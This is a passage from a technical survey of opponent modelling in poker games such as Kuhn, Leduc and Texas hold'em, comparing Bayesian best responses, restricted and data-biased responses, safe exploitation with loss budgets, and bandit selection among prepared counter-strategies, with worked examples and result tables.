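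The three methods can give different answers about whether to bluff. In the Kuhn example, bluffing with a jack is profitable if c is less than one third. After the two folds, the mean estimate of c is 0.29, so the Bayesian best response is to bluff. After the call, the mean is 0.56, so the best response is to check. The maximum a posteriori response is also to check, because the rival is now more likely to be loose. Thompson's response still bluffs 23% of the time. Those bluffs lose money if the rival is loose, but they also test whether the rival is loose, which the other two methods no longer do with their jacks.

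### Matches of 200 hands

Southey and colleagues tested all three responses in Leduc hold'em, averaging the results of 1,000 matches of 200 hands for each pairing. They published the winnings as graphs and described only the rankings in the text. Against random strategies from the prior, the three responses won similar amounts, and a Leduc version of Vexbot won clearly less. The maximum a posteriori and Thompson responses reached a steady win rate within ten hands, while the Bayesian best response took longer and was more erratic.

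No player can win on average against an exact equilibrium player, but the Bayesian players did slightly better than Vexbot. Vexbot sometimes wrongly estimated that its opponent could not lose and folded, which hid the cards that would have corrected the estimate.

Texas hold'em needed a different prior. A 200-hand match almost never reaches the same information set twice, so a player using a prior that treats each one separately learns nothing useful. An expert instead described a strategy with ten numbers. Five cover the rival's habits, such as how strong a hand it needs to raise and how often it bluffs compared with an equilibrium player. The other five describe how the rival thinks the player plays. Each hand then provides evidence about decisions that have not come up yet.

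The researchers tested only Thompson's response in this game, over 280 matches of 200 hands. It won about as much as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. They suggest that 200 hands may be too few to identify a good model in such a large game, even with this prior.

Southey and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible case for a Bayesian player is facing opponents drawn from its own prior. Random Leduc strategies also make large mistakes, so a player with only a rough model of them can win a lot. The tests show that the method learns quickly when its assumptions hold, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do against a person.

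### How much of a short match to spend learning

A player can also choose its actions to get more information. Hoehn and colleagues studied the trade-off between gaining information and winning now in Kuhn poker, with the learner as the first player. Once obvious mistakes are ruled out, the learner has only two things to estimate about its opponent: how often it calls with the queen (c) and how often it bluffs with the jack after a check (b). At equilibrium both are one third. The learner's best response is to bluff with the jack if c is below one third, call with the queen if b is above one third, and bet with the king if c is greater than b.

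The learner explores for a fixed number of hands, then plays the best response to its estimates for the rest of the match. While exploring, it forces as many showdowns as possible by betting with every jack, calling every bet with the queen, and betting with half its kings.

One of the six rivals in the study has c = 0.17 and b = 0.2. The payoffs imply that exploring against this rival loses about 2 cents per hand, while the best response wins about 5 cents, so fifty hands of exploration cost about $3.50 compared with knowing the rival's habits from the start. But guessing can cost more. A learner who assumed that both habits were 50% would never bluff and would always call with the queen, losing about $20 over 200 hands. An equilibrium player would lose about $11.

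Hoehn and colleagues found that switching to the best response at around hand 50 worked well in matches of up to 400 hands, although the estimates are still rough at that point. Getting close to the maximum win rate took about 200 hands of learning against this opponent and longer against most of the others. They also tried an implicit method, which chose among seven prepared strategies based on their results, but it had not reached the maximum after 900 hands.

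Exploration is a waste when the starting guess already leads to the right decisions. Another rival calls with the queen 75% of the time and bluffs with the jack 80% of the time. A player who assumes 50% for each will make the best play with a jack or a queen, and with a king both options are nearly equally good. Fifty hands of exploration would cost more than $10 and gain almost nothing. In fuller results from 2008, Hoehn and colleagues report that the best plan for a 200-hand match against two of six rivals was not to learn at all.

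The kind of rival is not known in advance. The learner can lose less while exploring by using an equilibrium strategy, which limits its average loss. Of the first player's many equilibrium strategies, the ones that bet most often with the king generally revealed the rival's habits faster. A prior worth 2 imaginary observations usually did better than one worth 20, and a weak prior with a bad guess often did better than a strong prior with a neutral one.

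### When more hands lead to the wrong strategy

Nobody expects a model to be perfect after a short match, but it should approach the truth over a long one. Ganzfried (2025) calls a method consistent if its model approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows without limit, and proves that the sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent.

The model is always a weighted average of the sampled strategies, so it cannot represent a strategy outside their range. If no sample plays rock more than half the time, no average of them can match an opponent who plays it 80% of the time.

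Ganzfried's second proof is more surprising because the program could reach the right answer. In it, a rival plays rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time, and the program has three samples.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Sample 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Sample 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

After t rounds, the rival has played each move about t/3 times. The samples' scores are therefore 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030, each to the power t/3, and the weight on sample 1 is

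1 / [1 + (0.018/0.032)^(t/3) + (0.030/0.032)^(t/3)]

This is 40% after 3 rounds, 65% after 30 and 99.8% after 300. In the limit it is 100%.

The three samples average exactly one third for each move, so with equal weights the program starts with the correct model and then moves away from it. Bayes' rule treats the samples as competing explanations, exactly one of which is true. None of these samples is true, so a weight of 99.8% on sample 1 means only that it fits much better than the other two.

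In this example the error does no harm, because any strategy would break even against this rival. The program ends up always playing scissors and breaks even, although its predicted gain is 0.2 points per round. It would lose heavily if the rival noticed and switched to rock.

A poker player whose model settles on the wrong strategy for a rival can make the same bad call forever. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks with a queen and the rival bets. The rival always bets with a king and bluffs with 25% of its jacks. One bet in five is then a bluff, so calling loses $1.20 on average, while folding loses $1. If the sampled strategy that ends up with all the weight has a bluffing rate of 40%, calling appears to lose only $0.86. The player therefore calls every time and loses an extra 20 cents on average, however many bluffs and kings it sees. If the sample's rate were 30%, the model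 would still be wrong, but the player would correctly fold, because an error changes the decision only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for calling.

Larger games make this error more likely, because each sample is a guess about every decision. Leduc hold'em has 468 information sets per player. In Southey and colleagues' matches against the equilibrium player, one of the 1,000 samples dominated the rest in fewer than 20 hands. Most of the rival's decisions had not come up by then, so the dominant sample's probabilities for them were still random.

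Ganzfried and Sun's game with the king and jack shows the effect on calling and folding. In one test, they set every prior parameter to 2 and never revealed the rival's card, so it was impossible to tell from the record whether big bets came more often from kings or jacks. The right response is to call every bet, which breaks even on average, while folding costs $1. Their own formula, which does not use samples, roughly broke even through 100 hands. The Bayesian best response with 10 samples lost $0.07 per hand at the start and $0.31 per hand after 100 hands.

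The likely reason is that among 10 random strategies, the ones that fit the betting best will happen to favour one card. The player starts folding to big bets once the model estimates that more than about 55% of them are made with kings. With 1,000 samples the loss after 25 hands was less than a cent, but this game has only two unknown probabilities. Ganzfried warns that the number of samples needed for strong play may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

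### Searching every strategy instead of a sample

Ganzfried's remedy is to search the whole space of strategies for the most probable one. This is difficult because the probabilities of a rival's actions in a hand multiply together. If a rival raises with a king in the first round and folds it in the second, the probability of that sequence is the product of two unknowns. A search over such products can get stuck on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

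The algorithm avoids this by using one variable, y, for each sequence of the rival's actions. Its value is the whole product. If the rival raises with a king 60% of the time, then at any later decision with that king, the values for raising and then folding, calling or raising again must add up to 0.6. The probability of any recorded hand, including one that ended in a fold, is now a weighted sum of these variables. The algorithm looks for the values that maximise

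Σ (α − 1) log y + Σ log(weighted sum of the y values that fit the hand)

The first sum runs over all the sequences and comes from the prior. The second runs over the recorded hands, with weights that depend on the deal. As long as every α in this formula is at least 1, the function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Maximising it is therefore a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. The program moves uphill in small steps, and after each step it shifts to the nearest set of values that forms a valid strategy.

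The result is the peak of the posterior, but the best strategy to respond to is the mean. Ganzfried uses the peak because it is much easier to compute. With only a few hands, the two can differ enough to lead to different actions.

He tested the algorithm in Kuhn poker against the same 100 random opponents he used to measure the value of a best response. Each match lasted 3,000 hands, and each sampling method used 10 samples.

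| | Expected winnings per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | $0.576 |
| Ganzfried's algorithm | $0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | $0.557 |
| Thompson's response | $0.547 |
| Maximum a posteriori response | $0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy | $0.173 |

The new algorithm overtook the sampling methods within 100 hands, and the sampling methods improved little after the first few hundred. But the differences are small, and 10 samples is a low number for such a small game. Even a method that converges to the wrong strategy got 97% of the available winnings, because an approximate model is usually good enough against random opponents.

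The proof of consistency also requires the player to keep using a set of strategies that, between them, would produce different observations against any two different rivals. Reaching all of the rival's decisions is not enough. In the game with the king and jack, one rival might bet big with every king and no jacks, and another might do the opposite. Both bet big half the time, so a player who never sees the cards or the winnings cannot tell them apart, even though the player should fold to the first rival's big bets and call the second's. In ordinary poker, the player could tell them apart by calling and seeing the cards.

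Nguyen and colleagues tested Ganzfried's algorithm in larger games. In a negotiation game where the rival can have more than 1.6 million action sequences, some runs had not finished after six days. Their version keeps only the decisions the rival might have faced in the recorded hands. In Leduc hold'em and a smaller negotiation game, it ran 269 times faster on average than Ganzfried's when the learner moved first and 32 times faster when the learner moved second, with similar results.

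They also found a simple fix for the rock-paper-scissors problem: their library method assumes that the rival picks one of the known strategies afresh for each hand, and estimates how often it picks each one. In Ganzfried's example, this would correctly give the three samples equal weight. Once the method had seen as many hands as the rival had information sets, its regret against rivals who did mix strategies from the library fell below 1% of what a player would lose by assuming random play. The Bayesian best response stayed between 7% and 15% however much data it had. As before, neither method helped against rivals outside the library.

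Meeting Ganzfried's condition can increase regret. Nguyen and colleagues had their faster algorithm choose a random action 10% of the time in Leduc hold'em, which guarantees enough information in the long run. Over 4,680 hands against rivals outside the library, its average regret rose from 0.49 times to 1.4 times that of a player who assumed random play.

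## How restricted responses profit from a model that may be wrong

A best response relies on every part of the model, including guesses about decisions the rival has never faced. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed limiting in advance the damage from a wrong model. They call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A player who accepts that much risk looks for the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model.

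### What a risk of 0.1 can buy

Suppose a player models a rival at rock-paper-scissors as playing rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win earns 1 point and a loss loses 1. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a game if the model is right, but a rival who switches to scissors then wins every game. The player wants an exploitability of no more than 0.1.

One way is to play paper 10% of the time and the equilibrium strategy (a third of each) the rest of the time. This earns a tenth of 0.25, or 0.025. A better way is to play rock 1/3 of the time, paper 1/3 + 0.1 and scissors 1/3 − 0.1. This strategy wins 0.2 a game on average against rock and loses 0.1 against either of the other moves, so against the model it earns

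0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05

The simple mixture loses 0.1 to scissors but breaks even against paper, so it uses only part of the risk the player has accepted. The better strategy loses 0.1 to each, which lets it win twice as much against rock with the same worst-case loss. No strategy within the cap wins more against rock, because a strategy's results against the three moves always add up to zero.

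Simple mixing is sometimes the best possible compromise, as *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves for matching pennies. In this game, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. With only two moves, a player has a single probability to adjust. A player who trusts its belief with probability λ gives up 1 − λ points if the belief is right and 1 + λ if it is completely wrong, compared with the best response in each case.

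The same is true of a bluff in Kuhn poker against an opponent who never calls with the queen but otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. If the first player bets with every king, bluffing with every jack gains $0.11 per hand over the game's value and risks $0.22. Bluffing with 63% of jacks gains $0.05 and risks $0.10.

### A rival who follows the model some of the time

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly was impractical in large games, but Johanson and colleagues found that solving a slightly altered game gives the same kind of strategy. Before each hand of the altered game, chance decides whether the rival must follow the model for the whole hand, which happens with probability p, or can play however it likes. The player knows p but never sees the outcome. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response.

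When the rival is free, it does as much damage as it can. The response is therefore the strategy that maximises

p × (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (winnings against the worst possible rival)

This also explains the paper's main theorem, that no strategy can earn more against the model than a restricted response without being more exploitable. If one could, it would have a higher total in this formula than the restricted response.

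In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response changes at two values of p.

| p | Rock, paper, scissors | Winnings against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Below 2/3, the free rival can play enough paper and scissors to hide the habit completely. At exactly 2/3, any mix of the strategies in the first two rows is equally good, including the one that risks 0.1. Earning the first two thirds of the possible profit requires only a third of the maximum risk. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where giving up a little profit removed much of the exploitability.

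They repeated their limit hold'em tournament with restricted responses, choosing p for each model so that the response's exploitability was about 0.1 big blinds per hand in the simplified game. The table compares these responses with the best responses to the same models.

| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Restricted response, against that program | Best response, average over eight rivals | Restricted response, average over eight rivals |
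|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +0.137 | +0.085 | −0.129 | +0.043 |
| A60 | +2.170 | +0.582 | −0.142 | +0.078 |
| A80 | +1.048 | +0.293 | −0.148 | +0.046 |
| S1239 | +0.106 | +0.111 | +0.003 | +0.059 |

No restricted response lost more than 0.045 big blinds per hand to any of the eight opponents. Restricted responses also performed better when the model was slightly wrong. For example, the restricted response to S1399 won 0.105 from the similar program S1239, almost as much as the response designed for S1239 won.

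But the near-equilibrium player CFR5 averaged 0.056 against the same opponents, about as much as the restricted responses. The response to A60 has the highest average only because it won so much from A60 itself, and it averaged less than 0.01 against the other seven. A restricted response limits the harm from misidentifying an opponent, but the player still needs a fairly good idea of whom it is facing to do better than a near-equilibrium player would.

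### Trusting the model only where there is data

The number p sets one level of confidence for the whole model, even though some decisions come up in nearly every hand and others almost never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this is a serious weakness. Their opponent was a slightly too aggressive program modelled on one called Orange. The best strategy against it in their simplified game would win 0.028 big blinds per hand.

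As p increased, the restricted responses won more and more against the model of Orange but eventually did worse against Orange itself. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable, and they could end up doing worse than an equilibrium strategy. A million hands of Orange playing against itself were no use either, because many situations never came up in those hands, and the model assumed that Orange would always call in them.

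A data-biased response replaces the single coin flip with one at every decision. The probability that the rival must follow the model at a decision depends on how often the player has seen the rival make that decision. In one version, the probability rises in equal steps and reaches its maximum at the tenth observation. If the maximum is 0.9, a decision with four observations gets a probability of 0.36. A decision with no observations gets zero, so the response is computed against the worst possible play there and the model no longer needs a default.

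This version helped with anywhere from 100 to a million hands of data, though 100 or 1,000 hands improved the winnings only slightly. It also worked with the records of Orange playing itself. Another version fully trusted any decision with even one observation, and it still did worse against Orange at high settings, so small samples were part of the problem, along with the assumption about calling.

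Johanson and Bowling also tried setting the probability to n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. They proved that this protects the player against a badly chosen prior. The response does as well as possible in the worst case over all Dirichlet priors worth at most s imaginary observations at each decision.

Their tests assumed that the player could see both players' cards in every recorded hand, which a real match doesn't allow.

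### Adjusting an equilibrium to what the rival does

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, built a program that models a rival using only the rival's public actions. The model starts as an approximate equilibrium strategy and is changed as little as possible to match the observed frequencies. If an equilibrium player would raise with 50% of its hands in some situation but the rival raises only 30% of the time, the program assumes that the rival does not raise with the weakest hands in the equilibrium player's raising range.

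To avoid overreacting to a few observations, the program adds five imaginary observations of equilibrium play to each situation. Suppose equilibrium play raises 50% of the time. If the rival has had two chances to raise and taken neither, the estimate falls to 2.5/7, or 36%. If the rival has raised 30 times in 100 chances, the estimate is 31%.

The program played an approximate equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match. It then switched to a best response to its model, which it updated every 50 hands. The table gives results from limit hold'em, including the first 1,000 hands.

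| Winnings in big blinds per hand | Near-equilibrium player | Program with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A player that always raises | 0.791 | 1.391 |
| GUS2 | 0.636 | 0.807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.665 | 1.156 |
| Tommybot | 0.552 | 1.054 |

Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the last three opponents because they were among the weakest entrants in recent computer poker competitions. The near-equilibrium player already won nearly as much from them as it would have from someone who folded every hand. These results show how much a model can add against very poor players, and Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest sticking to equilibrium play against strong ones.

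In its sixth hand after switching to the best response, the program lost a large pot to the player that always raises because its model of that player was wrong. After a long series of raises, the program held only a ten-high hand on the last card. It correctly inferred that its rival might also have a weak hand. But it had rarely seen this rival face a raise on the last card, so it assumed the rival would fold weak hands there, as the equilibrium strategy would. The program raised as a bluff, and the rival kept raising. The program's win rate against this player fell for several hundred hands before it recovered.

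A data-biased response would have treated the rival as free to make the most damaging choice at any decision where the rival had never been observed. The 2011 program instead assumed competent play there. That assumption is less cautious than it sounds, because competent players fold to some bluffs, so a best response may bluff in situations where the real rival never folds.

### Risking only what the rival has given away

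Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why a player that is ahead can't limit the danger by risking only its winnings. A player that has won $50 over 50 games may have been lucky against an equilibrium opponent. If it then gambles the $50 on an exploitable strategy, it can fall below the game's value on average over the whole match. They concluded in 2011 that no player can deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game.

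Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, proved themselves wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the solution, which is to count the rival's mistakes and ignore luck. A mistake counts as a gift if it costs the rival something on average against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running allowance, starting at zero, and updates it after every hand:

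new allowance = old allowance + u(s, t) − v

As before, s is the player's strategy and v is the value of the game. t is the strongest strategy that would have led the rival, with the cards it revealed, to make the plays the player just saw. One of the 2015 algorithms plays a best response to its model if that response's exploitability is within the allowance. Otherwise, it plays the best equilibrium strategy.

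In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player uses an equilibrium strategy that bets with every king, and the rival calls a bet with the jack. That call can never win, and it costs the rival an extra dollar whenever the first player has the king. The players are dealt these two cards in one deal in six, so the allowance rises by about $0.17, enough to cover one hand of the extra bluffing that risks $0.10. If the rival instead calls with the queen and loses to the king, the allowance stays the same, because calling with the queen is a reasonable play against this strategy.

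The guarantee rules out some easy profits. In rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, so the rival can never give a gift. The player must therefore keep playing each move a third of the time, even against someone who always chooses rock.

The algorithm above also assumes that the player sees the rival's cards after every hand. In Kuhn poker, a rival who folds a king to a bet gives the player a gift, but if the card stays hidden, the player cannot tell that fold from one with a jack.

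The 2015 algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the player starts with. The guarantee is weaker if the starting strategy is poor, but the player can still exploit rivals without lowering its worst-case result.

### Checking the strategy before playing it

With a restricted response, the player sets p and accepts whatever exploitability results. Li and Huang set a limit on exploitability first and measure every new strategy before using it. Their program begins each match with an equilibrium strategy and looks for habits in the rival's play.

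Li and Huang's method sorts the rival's decisions in Leduc hold'em into 12 groups by betting round, card strength and whether the rival is facing a bet. When the cards are hidden, it divides the observation among the hands the rival could hold. For each of the 30 action frequencies in these groups, it maintains a confidence sequence, a range of plausible values that stays reliable however often it is checked. Ordinary 95% ranges, if checked after every hand, will eventually produce a false alarm. Li and Huang make their ranges wide enough that, under their statistical assumptions, all 30 contain the true frequencies throughout the match with 95% probability.

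The program flags a habit only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 10% of the time in some group and a rival folds 28%. After 100 observations, Li and Huang's formula gives a range of 28% plus or minus 23 points, compared with about 9 points for an ordinary 95% range, so the program doesn't flag the habit. After 1,000 observations the range is about 21% to 35%, which is just far enough from 10% for the program to flag it.

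The model then uses the end of the range nearest to equilibrium, so in this example it assumes the rival folds 21% of the time. It also assumes equilibrium play wherever it has flagged nothing. That assumption misled the 2011 program, but here the program computes a restricted response with p applied at each decision, which allows for the rival behaving differently from the model.

Before playing this strategy, the program works through the entire game to calculate exactly how exploitable the strategy is. If the result is more than 0.15 chips per hand, the program uses a strategy with a lower p instead. It runs this check at six points in an 800-hand match, raising p by at most two steps each time. Because the check doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the winnings but cannot push the expected loss beyond the limit.

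Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted rivals in Leduc hold'em. Half made one or two blatant mistakes, and the other half made small errors throughout. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the matches.

| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Rivals exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not checked |
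| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm that exploiting the weakness is profitable. Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as this rule. The half-and-half mixture gained slightly more than Li and Huang's method, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the limit. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing in an extreme strategy adds a lot of exploitability for what it gains.

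The 6.2 is measured against a weak alternative. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 used the same cautious model and gained almost as much, so most of the improvement comes from combining that model with a restricted response. The check matters because nobody could be sure beforehand that 0.5 would be safe. In a smaller test, fixing p at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248.

Even the best of these methods captured only about a fifth of the available winnings, largely because evidence was scarce. An 800-hand match gives between 40 and 155 observations per group. In a separate test with a more sensitive detector, the method acted against only 1 of the 12 rivals with small errors after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Obvious mistakes can also go unexploited if they are rare. In a version of Leduc with five ranks, three rivals made errors worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand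 to a best response, but only in a situation that seldom came up. The method gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

The exact check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it has to cover every possible line of play, so it can't be used in full Texas hold'em. For that game, Li and Huang would need an approximate check that still gives a reliable upper limit.

### Rivals who feign a habit

A rival can also create a false habit on purpose, wait for the player to respond and then exploit the response. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a rival can play rock half the time for 100 games against an equilibrium player and lose nothing on average. If the player then switches to paper every time and takes 20 games to notice that the rival has switched to scissors, the player loses 20 points. If the exploitability of the player's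 strategy were capped at 0.1 points per game, the loss would be about 2 points.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes protection against such traps from the ability to keep profiting when the model is inaccurate, and finds that most earlier methods provide only one of the two. The 2015 algorithms protect against traps because the player's allowance builds up only after the rival has lost value through mistakes, and on average the rival cannot win back more than it lost.

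Li and Huang's budget for expected losses renews on every hand, and the player doesn't have to earn it first. At 0.15 chips per hand, the guarantee allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over an 800-hand match. Neural networks trained to exploit their opponents usually have no such limit.

In practice the losses were much smaller. Li and Huang tested the program against a rival that showed a strong habit until the program responded, then switched to the best response to the program's new strategy. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with its budget, or about 7 chips over the match, and 1.25 per hand without it. Against a rival that knew the program's strategy and played a best response on every hand, the program lost at most 0.063 chips per hand with the budget and an average of 1.79 without it.

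A third rival played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then developed a strong habit. The program detected the change so slowly that it never stopped playing its equilibrium strategy. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands against these three kinds of rival in Leduc, five-rank Leduc and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the 0.005 they allowed for numerical error. Since the limit follows from the mathematics, the audit is mainly evidence that the program computes it correctly.

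Slow detection also makes traps harder to set. In Liar's Dice, small errors spread across the rival's play never triggered a response within 800 hands. To bait the program, Li and Huang had to use a rival that challenged bids far too rarely. Against a best response, that habit would have lost the rival up to 0.40 points a game, where the winner gets 1 point.

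## How a poker agent can choose among counter-strategies prepared in advance

Li and Huang's program can compute new responses during a match because Leduc hold'em is small. In Texas hold'em the calculation takes too long, so Bard and colleagues prepare a "portfolio" of restricted responses to past opponents beforehand. During the match, their agent shifts play towards whichever response is earning the most.

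### Thirteen responses, cut to four

The Annual Computer Poker Competition publishes match records that show every card. From the 2010 records, Bard and colleagues took at least 8.4 million hands for each of 13 programs and computed a counter-strategy to each, called a data-biased response. They kept each response's exploitability at about 0.1 big blinds per hand in a simplified game.

A long list of counter-strategies takes more hands to search, and some add little to the others. To shorten the list, Bard and colleagues used mimics of the opposing programs, which are a by-product of calculating the counter-strategies. Each mimic copies its program's recorded habits and plays defensively where the records are thin. The researchers scored a portfolio by assuming that the player always picks the best counter-strategy in it for each mimic.

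| Winnings | Mimic 1 | Mimic 2 | Mimic 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Response C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The method starts with A, which has the highest total. Adding B would raise the score to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1, but adding C would raise it to 1.3, so the method adds C next even though it is the weakest response on its own. Adding whichever response raises the score most at each step always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a portfolio of the same size. Bard and colleagues built a portfolio of four responses this way.

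A portfolio should group rivals by which response works best against them, because rivals who play alike may need different responses. In Kuhn poker, Hoehn and colleagues' rules for how the first player should play each card divide all sensible rivals into six groups, each with its own best response. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, drew 200 random rivals and repeatedly merged the groups for which sharing a response lost the least winnings. This recovered the six groups exactly, while a standard method that groups rivals by similarity of play still lost some winnings with twelve groups. In Leduc hold'em, seven groups based on responses did about as well as 64 based on similarity, but the response-based method needs too many response calculations for Texas hold'em.

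### Why luck makes the choice slow

Choosing from the portfolio is a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

In poker, luck hides the differences. Suppose the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 5 units. The average over n hands then has a standard error of 5/√n, and an edge of 0.1 units per hand stands out at the usual 95% level when

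n = (1.96 × 5 / 0.1)² ≈ 9,600 hands

Even with that many hands, a real edge of 0.1 would pass the test only half the time. Passing it four times in five takes about 19,600 hands. Comparing two responses takes more hands because both averages are uncertain. Detecting a real difference of 0.1 between them half the time takes about 19,200 hands with each. Matches in the 2011 competition lasted 3,000 hands.

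A player does not need that much certainty to profit, though. Confusing two responses that differ by 0.1 costs only 0.1 per hand, while a difference of 1 unit shows up in about 96 hands. Bard and colleagues therefore use a bandit algorithm, Exp4, that shifts play gradually. Each response gets a weight proportional to

e^(η × its estimated total winnings so far)

with η set to 0.025. If one of four responses is 100 units ahead of the other three, its weight is about 12 times each of theirs, and it gets 80% of the play. A response that is better by 0.1 units per hand takes 1,000 hands, on average, to build that lead.

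### Learning about responses the player did not use

A poker agent can learn about every prepared response from a single hand, whereas a gambler choosing among slot machines learns only about the one just played. Suppose the agent acts first in Kuhn poker, holds a jack, and faces an opponent who folds to every bet. Response A bluffs with 10% of jacks and response B with 50%. If the agent weights the two responses equally, it bluffs with 30% of jacks.

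If the player bluffs and wins $1, B would have made that bet 0.5/0.3 times as often as the mixture did, so B's estimate for the hand is $1.67, while A's is $0.33. If the player checks and loses $1, the estimates are −$0.71 for B and −$1.29 for A. Over many jacks, the estimates average $0 for B and −$0.80 for A, which are the correct values. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Estimating a response's value from hands played by a mixture of responses fails if the response makes a play that the mixture never makes, because then no hand contains evidence about that play. Bard and colleagues prevent this by giving every response at least 2% of the weight in the mixture.

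The player can also score cards it did not hold, because a rival who cannot see the player's cards would have acted the same way whatever they were. If a rival in Kuhn poker calls a bet and shows a queen, the player knows that a king would have won $2 and a jack would have lost $2, whichever of the two it held. In Texas hold'em, one hand provides such a result for every pair of cards the player could have had, and for every point at which the player could have folded. If the rival's cards stay hidden, the method is slightly biased, since some of the imagined pairs may include a card the rival was holding.

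### Measuring decisions instead of results

Another way to reduce the noise is to judge decisions by their expected winnings. A tool called DIVAT compares the player's expected winnings with those of a baseline strategy given the same cards. Suppose a player with a 70% chance of winning at showdown bets 1 unit and the rival calls, while the baseline strategy would have checked. The bet is worth 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4 units on average. DIVAT credits the player with 0.4 units whether the last card is good or bad, while the bet itself wins or loses a full unit.

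DIVAT needs both players' cards, which are not revealed when a player folds. In *On Combining Decisions from Multiple Expert Imitators for Performance*, Rubin and Watson (2011) therefore applied it only to hands that reached a showdown and counted the actual winnings for the rest. Their portfolio imitated three programs from the 2010 competition. Each imitator stores a program's past decisions, finds the recorded situation most like the current one and copies what the program did. Each had two versions, one that always took the program's most frequent action and one that mixed actions in the same proportions as the program.

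For each hand, the program picked one imitator with a bandit algorithm called UCB1, which chooses the option with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of hands so far and n_j the number played with that option. The second term favours options the player has rarely tried.

In limit hold'em, the selecting player averaged 0.351 big blinds per hand against two opponents, compared with 0.340 for the best single imitator, but the margins of error overlap. Its choices were also poor. Against one opponent, AlistairBot, it most often chose an imitator that won 0.634 in its own matches, while the best imitator, which won 0.695, was its third most frequent choice. If each imitator had kept winning at its own rate, choosing them in that order of frequency could have averaged at most about 0.66, yet the selecting player won 0.688. Either it was lucky or the changes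 of style disrupted AlistairBot's attempts to exploit its opponent.

In no-limit hold'em, the selecting player won 0.963, while the best single imitator won 1.286. Rubin and Watson point out that no-limit has larger pots and more hands that end in a fold, so the results are noisier and DIVAT applies to fewer hands.

*AIVAT* (2016) introduced a later method that combines the imagined hands with corrections for lucky cards and for the player's own random choices. It cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds, so only about a tenth as many hands are needed. In the example above, 9,600 hands would become roughly 1,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction in standard deviation, 68%, over a million no-limit hands that a program played against itself.

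AIVAT is best known for evaluating a program's overall performance, where the main constraint is human time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a no-limit program whose match against four professionals lasted 20 days.

### What selection added

Bard and colleagues first tested their portfolios against the mimics in 3,000-hand matches. The first column of results covers the four mimics that the small portfolio was built to beat, and the second covers all 13.

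| Winnings in big blinds per hand | Four mimics | Thirteen mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 0.369 | 0.174 |
| One response to the four programs' pooled data | 0.683 | 0.275 |
| Four responses, chosen by UCB1 | 0.680 | 0.275 |
| Thirteen responses, weighted by Exp4 | 0.660 | 0.290 |
| Four responses, weighted by Exp4 | 0.733 | 0.293 |

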